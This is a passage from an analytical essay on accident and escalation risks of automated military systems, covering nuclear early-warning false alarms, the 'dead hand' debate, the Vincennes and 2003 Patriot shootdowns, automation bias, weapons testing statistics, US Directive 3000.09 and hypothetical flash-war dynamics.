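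Now suppose a war is going badly and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 each day. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensors would detect 99 of them. They would also give about 10 false alarms on the other 9,900 days, so about 91 per cent of alarms (99 out of 109) would be correct.

In the second case, the sensors still give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and a false alarm looks the same on the screen as it did in peacetime. But a sensible officer who would have dismissed it in peacetime now has good reason to believe it. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits low tension for the initial scepticism in 1979. Low tension was therefore a safeguard, and a war would remove it.

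Leaders also have to guess the daily chance of attack, and fear can make them guess too high. If they put it at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will be 91 per cent confident in an alarm that has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Over 100 days of such a crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10 per cent.

A second sensor of a different kind helps a great deal. The table assumes that it is as good as the first and that their faults are unrelated.

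| Chance of attack that day | Alarm from one sensor, no second sensor | Both sensors report an attack | First sensor reports an attack, second does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

*Chance that an attack is really under way.*

Even in the bottom row, which assumes a bad war, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91 to 9 per cent if the second sensor detects nothing. American officers relied on this kind of check in 1979 and 1980.

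War can also weaken the check. If jamming or bombing has left the second sensor able to detect only half of all attacks, the absence of a warning from it is much weaker evidence that the first alarm is false, and the probability of a real attack rises from 9 per cent to 83 per cent. The check works only if the sensors are independent. Several command posts that receive their data from one computer may all show the same attack, but their agreement is no better evidence than a single report. Requiring both sensors to agree before anyone may act would increase the share of real attacks missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

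The assumed rate of 1 false alarm in 1,000 days may be too low. Hart and Goldwater list four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when a possible threat led to a conference of senior officers, or about one every 160 days up to the date of their report. The causes included the computer faults, a decaying rocket body in low orbit, and a real Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path.

### Why machine learning does not simply cure this

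Software that learns from data might reduce false alarms. It could learn to recognize missile launches from real examples, since states still test missiles, and American satellites were already comparing heat signatures with those of earlier Soviet launches in 1980. But nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue for more automation but acknowledge that nuclear war differs from the board game Go, which a program mastered through an iterative process. In nuclear conflict, they write, "there is no iterative learning process."

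Simulated data reflects its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. A program trained on it might miss an enemy who attacks differently, or raise an alarm over a harmless event that nobody thought to simulate, such as sunlight on clouds at a rare angle. It would probably also have classified the 1979 attack on NORAD's screens as real with high confidence, since that attack was simulated too. Officers rejected the warning because they could compare it with sensors that the test had not affected.

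Engineers also cannot easily show that the software has improved. They would need about 3,000 days of operation, or more than eight years, without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that it gives fewer than 1 in 1,000 days. A major software update could restart the count. Engineers could not measure the software's detection rate against real attacks.

Even if false alarms fell to 1 in 100,000 days, an alarm in peacetime would still be wrong about 91 per cent of the time. In the bad war, an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the rare false alarm would be even harder to doubt, and automation bias would add to the difficulty.

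### The American proposal of 2019

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that a president might soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They suggested that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

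Perimeter's crew had to confirm nuclear explosions before it could act. The proposed American system borrows the Soviet system's name but would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could lead directly to a launch. Automation would save the minutes a president needs to decide, but officers used those same minutes to identify the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

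The authors were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea", acknowledged its many failures and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the United States chose. They considered three other remedies: building forces better able to survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or putting US missiles close enough to adversaries to shorten their warning time and push them towards arms control.

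The first of these is closest to the Soviet reasoning behind Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin objected that it would mean accepting many American deaths before any response, and that it might require missiles on roads and railways. But an automatic launch could prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, not once missiles were in flight. American submarines at sea already give a president some reason to wait. The strongest argument for the proposal is that an attack could destroy the president's means of giving orders, but in that case a system that waits for explosions would carry less risk of a mistaken war.

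The reaction was mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. That is blunt but fair, because the software would choose the response and order it. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, agreed that Russia was fielding threatening new weapons but argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he favoured using AI across the military but was hesitant about using it in nuclear command and control.

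Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They cited China's nuclear build-up, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, and North Korea's growing arsenal. By then the US government had publicly promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

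## 1988–2003: air-defence systems that fired on the wrong aircraft

Keeping a human in the loop prevents an accident only if that person notices the machine's errors without adding new ones. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain fired.

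### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, revised rules allowed commanders to fire without waiting to be shot at. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the shooting from the ship's data tapes and from testimony.

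The Vincennes left for the Gulf on five days' notice, dropping out of one fleet exercise and missing two others that ships bound for the region normally completed. The inquiry still judged the ship adequately trained, even though the crew had no combat experience and one of the air-defence officers had not finished qualifying for his post.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Aegis detected the airliner at once and recorded its altitude and the civilian code from its transponder. The crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Then a petty officer using a separate device read a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because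 he had left the device's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away.

One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner's pilot did not answer the ship's radio warnings, probably because he was too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he held off, because the ship had detected no military radar signals from it. By then one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

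At about 15 miles another petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. According to the tapes, it was climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

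A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack he expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

An automatic system might not have spared the airliner either. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came from that airfield, headed for the ship and ignored warnings would have led to the same result. The display design also contributed, because the large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. On the frigate USS Sides, which was 18 miles away and not fighting gunboats at the time, the captain judged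 the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew took it for a civilian flight.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the false reports. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last of them might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were probably not decisive, given the other uncertainties and the shortage of time. Crowe was not a detached judge, as he had made errors in his first public account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* listed them, including his claims that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although the ship had said in its warnings that it was in international waters.

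Many Iranians believed that the attack was deliberate. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, for several reasons, and did not widen the war. The case shows how readily people mistake an accident for a deliberate act. It provides little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, a human is "in the loop" and must approve each engagement. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless the human supervising it, who is "on the loop", intervenes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to trust this automation. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

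The automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among many more aircraft, and Hawley and his colleagues found its software too "brittle" there, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But people are too slow to intercept a ballistic missile manually, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he warned against relying on automatic mode, without success.

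The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several faults that coincided:

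- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's ordinary descent met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not replying, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
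- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognize generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it lacked its own link to headquarters. The Ministry says the crew launched the missile, but Hawley treats the loss as a failure of automatic operation, so it is unclear whether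 the crew gave an order or let the system proceed.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that crews could check again before anything fired. The computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a launcher that is ready and has a target fires. One shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last e-mail home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003).

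A short-range ballistic missile flies for a few minutes at most, so the officer had little time to check. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence if the same interference had produced what they all saw. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the U.S. missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

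Between these two losses, on 24 March, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt. Fox News reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and had to assume that a missile might be seconds away. The Patriot never fired, and the final misidentification was human, but the machine's false threat signal had prompted the pilot to shoot. If the aircraft and the battery had belonged to different countries, each country would have had some reason to call the other the aggressor.

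### Who or what was to blame

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot a substantial success in Iraq. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. But two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged as missiles were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited a heavy missile attack, were a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

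The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It was also puzzled that the encrypted identification system had performed so poorly in many earlier exercises and that nobody had properly fixed it.

Hawley put more weight on supervision. He argued that watching an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and that the Army had not prepared crews for it. A general asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic. Hawley thought better technology would not be enough, because the human side is often harder to get right. The Patriot also gave its operators few opportunities to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

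Neither the board nor Hawley blamed the losses on fielding the weapon too early, though Riggs (2004), in the television investigation *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic problems with a recent upgrade had contributed. The Patriot had been in service for 19 years and the side using it was winning easily, so the cases are poor evidence that desperate states field bad weapons. They are more relevant to what happens when a weapon meets conditions its makers did not prepare it for, and here wartime haste did matter. One battery went into action without its communications equipment, much as the Vincennes had sailed before completing its exercises.

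*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and that certification should come before the contract. The standby order supports this to some extent. Commanders could change the procedure within days but not the software, and their change created the conditions for the second accident. Over years, however, the Army could change both the software and the training, as the Defense Science Board proposed, so the claim is strongest for a short war.

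### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so most of its problems can wait.

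The loss of the Tornado fits this theory well. A dead transponder, missing codes, broad criteria and a delayed shipment of radios might each have been harmless alone. The loss of the F/A-18 fits it even better, because Perrow warned that added safety measures also add new interactions. The standby order was such a measure, and because of it an instruction to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

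Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which seemed to contradict Perrow because they ran complex, dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. High-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, attributes this record to leaders who put safety first, backup staff and equipment, constant training, and a habit of reporting errors without fear of punishment. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

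Accident counts can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents should happen. Two wrong shots could pass for high reliability when measured against 41,000 sorties, but not against 11 engagements. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear forces and found more close calls than high-reliability theory would predict, though none ended in an accidental nuclear detonation.

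High-reliability theory is probably right that organizations can do much better than Perrow feared when they practise the real task every day and learn from it. Air traffic controllers handle real aircraft on every shift, but a Patriot crew may never see an enemy missile before the war starts. The Army's failure to fix the identification system suggests that it was not learning well even from its exercises. Crews are likely to be even less prepared in an army that is losing, because experienced crews die and their replacements get less training.

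### Automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people behave when they work with a machine that is usually right. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the gauges were always correct.

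When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time even though the gauges contradicted it, which psychologists call errors of commission.

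The students were not trained operators, and no lives were at stake in the simulation. But in a related 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots shut down a simulated engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there, much as the sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet.

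In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, which is closer to the military task. Respondents gave an answer, could then see advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

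The result suggests that brief familiarization could make operators worse, by giving them confidence without teaching them where the system fails. That is a concern for an army that trains new crews in weeks. But the survey used members of the public in a low-stakes task, and soldiers with long experience of a particular system may behave differently.

The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado in Kuwait look like a case of automation bias, and less trust in the computer would have helped, though their transponder check had also seemed to confirm its classification. Officers on the Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. They accepted what colleagues said over what the machine displayed, so more trust in it would have helped. Stanislav Petrov, who rejected the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, distrusted a system that happened to be wrong. A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine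 is therefore of little use. Operators need to know when the machine tends to fail, and they learn this from tests and exercises that include failures.

### What a clean test record proves

Cutting tests short makes it more likely that a weapon's faults go unnoticed. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p each time it engages. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a mistake.

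| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the trials cannot rule out | Wrong engagements this would allow in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred clean trials still allow for up to 100 wrong engagements in 10,000. The weapon may be far better than that, but the testers can't tell. A government that stops at 300 clean trials instead of 3,000 accepts a possible failure rate ten times as high.

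The Patriot's record shows how much testing it can take to find a rare fault. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. If testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past Patriot batteries under exactly the conditions of the war, they would have had about a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no shooting. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no worse than one in 20,500, they would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shooting.

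No armed force tests on that scale with real aircraft, but engineers also run simulations, examine components, analyse the code and draw on experience with earlier models, which can justify confidence after fewer live trials. These methods work best when engineers understand the mechanism. They work worst for software that has learned its rules from data, because nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will respond to an unfamiliar input.

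The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the war. If the battlefield differs from the test range, the true failure rate can be anything. Testing Patriot against waves of incoming missiles would have revealed little about how it would perform in a sky where nearly everything was friendly. A capable enemy makes matters worse by looking for inputs that cause mistakes and repeating them. If a weapon always misreads one decoy that the testers never used, its measured failure rate could be close to zero until the enemy discovers that decoy, and close to 100 per cent afterwards.

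### One fault in every copy

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, points out that a soldier who makes a mistake usually makes it alone, but every copy of a weapon's software has the same fault, so all the copies can fail in the same way under similar conditions. His analysis focuses on how much damage they can do before somebody regains control.

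Suppose 100 launchers face the same unusual signal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it and firing. On average, one launcher will fire wrongly, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more launchers fire is less than one in a million. If all the launchers share one fault that the signal has a 1 per cent chance of triggering, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fire, and otherwise none do. An adversary might accept that a single missile was an accident, but would have good reason to think that a hundred had been launched on orders.

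In 2003 about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. Eleven days passed between the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, which gave commanders time to change the procedure, although the change backfired. Weapons that react to each other within seconds would not give them that time, which is why some analysts fear a "flash war".

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct every copy, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one crew at a time. A force can also limit how many shots a weapon may fire before a person reauthorizes it, stagger software updates so that not every unit runs the same version, or keep some units under manual control. These three measures all reduce speed or firepower, and a losing army is least able to give up either.

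## 2012–2021: the first US rules and the first studies of escalation at machine speed

An armed force under pressure is unlikely to keep limits on automatic fire unless a rule requires it to. In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. It reissued the directive in January 2023 with more detail but few new restrictions. An order to revise it again followed in 2026.

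### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people inside and outside the Pentagon have read it in both ways. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase "human in the loop" was left out on purpose. The US government also opposes the phrase "meaningful human control", which he thinks implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

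In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can also exercise this judgment well before the weapon fires. Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person can handle. He argues that the operator exercises judgment by switching modes, and the commander by authorizing the gun's use. He applies the same reasoning to a future uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers after a commander has approved the mission. He is warier of an autonomous tank, because it would meet a much greater variety of targets and surroundings.

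This position is consistent, and it leaves an identifiable person responsible for each attack. But almost any attack meets the standard once a trained commander has knowingly switched on the weapon. The Patriot crews of 2003 arguably met it. Protection against accidents therefore has to come mainly from tests and reviews.

### Tests, senior review and exemptions

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, however it is bought. Engineers must check the hardware and software. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and confirm that the software can quickly take in new data. Later changes to the weapon require further tests.

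The directive sets no minimum number of trials, so a service could call either 300 or 3,000 trials "rigorous". The Department of Defense also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. In a desperate war, officials would probably accept more unintended attacks.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

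| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed ships and vehicles, and aimed only at equipment | No, since 2023 |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
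| Other autonomous weapons | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers them |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds of review. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the tests were realistic, that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A weapon already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely opponents change substantially. Sending a prototype into combat counts as fielding, so a service can't avoid review by calling a weapon experimental.

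The exemptions from the extra review cover automatic defences such as Patriot and Aegis. Crews have decades of experience with these systems, which is some reason to exempt them, but an imperfect one, because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The 2023 version also exempts networked defences whose weapons are located away from the base they protect. The exemption covers only weapons designed to let an operator intervene, but it is unclear what happens if the network link fails in battle. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon could keep firing with no supervisor able to see what it was doing. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the same outlet that "defending" an uncrewed vehicle could cover a great deal. For example, a supply robot that wandered near enemy tanks might open fire on them in self-defence, endangering the people inside.

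There is little evidence on how strict the reviewers are. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or the department had waived the review. In 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on particular weapons.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Both the 2012 and the 2023 versions let the department skip senior review in an emergency. Under the 2023 version, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may "request a Deputy Secretary of Defense waiver of the requirements in this section" in "cases of urgent military need". The deputy secretary, the department's second-highest civilian, can waive both rounds of approval and the whole list of things the reviewers must verify.

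A waiver leaves the testing requirement in force, because that requirement is in a different section of the directive. The requirement for human judgment, the law of war, and each service's duty to carry out its own legal review also continue to apply. A service may not use a waiver to field an untested weapon, but the waiver removes the review in which senior officials would have checked whether the tests were good enough. The Pentagon's director of operational testing still evaluates the weapons he oversees, but the directive gives him no veto over fielding.

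In a losing war this provision matters more than any other in the directive. The directive does not define urgent military need, and a country facing defeat will almost always have one. The directive also sets no expiry date for a waiver and requires no review afterwards. The officials who ask for a waiver may want the weapon badly, and the deputy secretary who grants it is a political appointee in a government that may fall if it loses the war. If that government has begun to gamble for resurrection, the deputy secretary is poorly placed to stop it. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, but not to obtain its consent.

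There is a reasonable case for the waiver. A ship's crew under attack by a new type of missile may be safer if it can use an interceptor that has passed its tests but still lacks the required signatures. The directive is also department policy, not a statute, so without a waiver, officials could rewrite the whole text, perhaps including the tests. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist built from rules that weapons must meet anyway. Waiving it would then give up little as long as the services apply those rules faithfully under pressure, but the review exists partly in case they don't.

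The United States is also not the country most likely to be losing a war for survival. But Horowitz offers the directive as a model for other governments, and a government that copied it would probably copy the waiver too.

### How a flash war might unfold

Testers can examine their own side's weapons but not how those weapons will interact with an enemy's. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) observed that this interaction had received little systematic study. Chinese scholars had described combat too fast for people to control as a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans had called it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that in such a war leaders might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end the fighting.

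A flash war is a conflict that starts or grows because automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. As a hypothetical example, Red and Blue each have 100 armed uncrewed boats in a disputed strait. Both sides have given their boats the same two rules:

1. If an enemy boat holds a targeting radar on you for ten seconds, fire one missile at it.
2. For every boat your side loses, fire missiles at two enemy boats.

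Either rule could be seen as self-defence. Suppose that each missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and always hits, and that Blue's software mistakes one Red boat's navigation radar for a targeting radar.

| Time | Event | Red boats lost so far | Blue boats lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Blue misreads the radar | 0 | 0 |
| 10 s | Blue fires 1 missile | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | Red loses 1 boat and fires 2 missiles | 1 | 0 |
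| 50 s | Blue loses 2 and fires 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 s | Red loses 4 and fires 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 90 s | Blue loses 8 and fires 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 110 s | Red loses 16 and fires 32 | 21 | 10 |
| 130 s | Blue loses 32 and fires 64 | 21 | 42 |
| 150 s | Red loses 64 | 85 | 42 |

An officer who needed one minute to understand what was happening would find three boats sunk. One who needed two minutes would find 31.

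Either side could end the exchange alone, but only by leaving the other's last attack unanswered. If, at 60 seconds, Blue's commander ordered his boats to stop firing, the four missiles already in the air would still sink four Red boats, and Red's reply would sink eight of his. Blue would end with ten boats lost to Red's five, and its commander would have to explain why he had stopped.

Whether an exchange grows depends on both sides' rules. If each Red loss leads on average to *r* Blue losses, and each Blue loss to *b* Red losses, a full round multiplies the losses by *r* × *b*, which is 2 × 2 = 4 in the example. The exchange tends to die out if the product is below 1. Suppose Blue answered only one loss in four, with a single missile, while Red kept its rule. The product would be 0.5, and the original mistake would lead to the loss of about six boats in all. One cautious side can therefore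 be enough to keep an exchange from growing, but Blue's engineers can measure only *b*, because Red keeps its software secret. Red's next update might also change *r*.

The US directive provides a partial safeguard by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. This would stop a boat that wandered out of the strait, but it might not stop this exchange, because every missile after the first mistake follows the commander's rules.

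The example exaggerates the danger. Real missiles miss, boats run out of them, and many targets are out of range. Also, most automatic weapons now in service are defensive. A Phalanx gun fires at an incoming missile, not at the ship that launched it, so two ships armed only with such guns could not start a chain like this one. A flash war requires weapons that automatically attack the other side's launchers, bases or networks. Attacks on computer networks may be more worrying, because no physical weapon has to travel to the target.

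### The Flash Crash of 2010

The term comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed within minutes, though no programmer had intended a crash. The Dow Jones index was at one point almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, but it soon regained most of the sudden drop. US regulators later found that a large automated sell order had reached the market when traders were already nervous, and that fast trading programs had then traded the same futures contracts back and forth.

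The exchange that traded the futures automatically paused trading for five seconds, which helped to end the crash, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators then added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single share when its price moves too sharply, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes. They also revised the existing circuit breakers for the whole market. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safes.

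The comparison shows how programs that each follow sensible rules can together produce a disaster, but it is much less useful for judging how likely a flash war is or how one would end. An exchange can impose the same halt on everyone who trades there, but no one has that authority over two countries at war. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd of that afternoon's trades, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. A falling price attracts buyers, but a weakened enemy may attract further attacks.

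Each side could try to install its own circuit breaker. Defense One (2015) proposes keeping a person in the loop and cites Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. But Petrov had minutes to decide, and in the example with the boats a minute is already too late. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests an automatic breaker that would restrict what AI systems may do once the fighting passes a set intensity. This could work in a confrontation that neither side wants to become a war. In a war, an enemy who discovered the threshold could cross it on purpose to trigger the restrictions on the other side's weapons. A losing state would also have a strong incentive to switch off its own breaker.

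### The wish to act first

Governments might accept these dangers because they fear being slow. In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and deterrence. According to GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the two central characteristics of these weapons are that they may operate faster and may leave people with less control over choices in battle.

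The speed of autonomous weapons gives a government a reason to field them early, since a rival that has them may be able to act before the government can respond. The fear of being too slow can also cause escalation once a crisis begins. Horowitz wrote in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can make defeat as well as victory come faster. A government that expects to lose within hours if it is hit first has a reason to strike before it is sure that an attack is coming.

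A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a government values continued peace at 0.9, on a scale where victory is 1 and defeat is 0. With slow weapons, the side that attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, so the side that waits and suffers the attack wins 40 per cent. Let *q* be the chance, in this government's estimate, that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is then worth

0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.9 − 0.5*q*,

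and attacking is worth 0.6. Attacking is better only if *q* is above 60 per cent.

Now suppose both sides have fast autonomous weapons, and whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.7*q* and attacking is worth 0.8, so attacking is better once *q* is above about 14 per cent. A much weaker suspicion is now enough to start a war, even though neither side has become stronger than the other and both still prefer peace. Each government also knows that the other is doing the same calculation.

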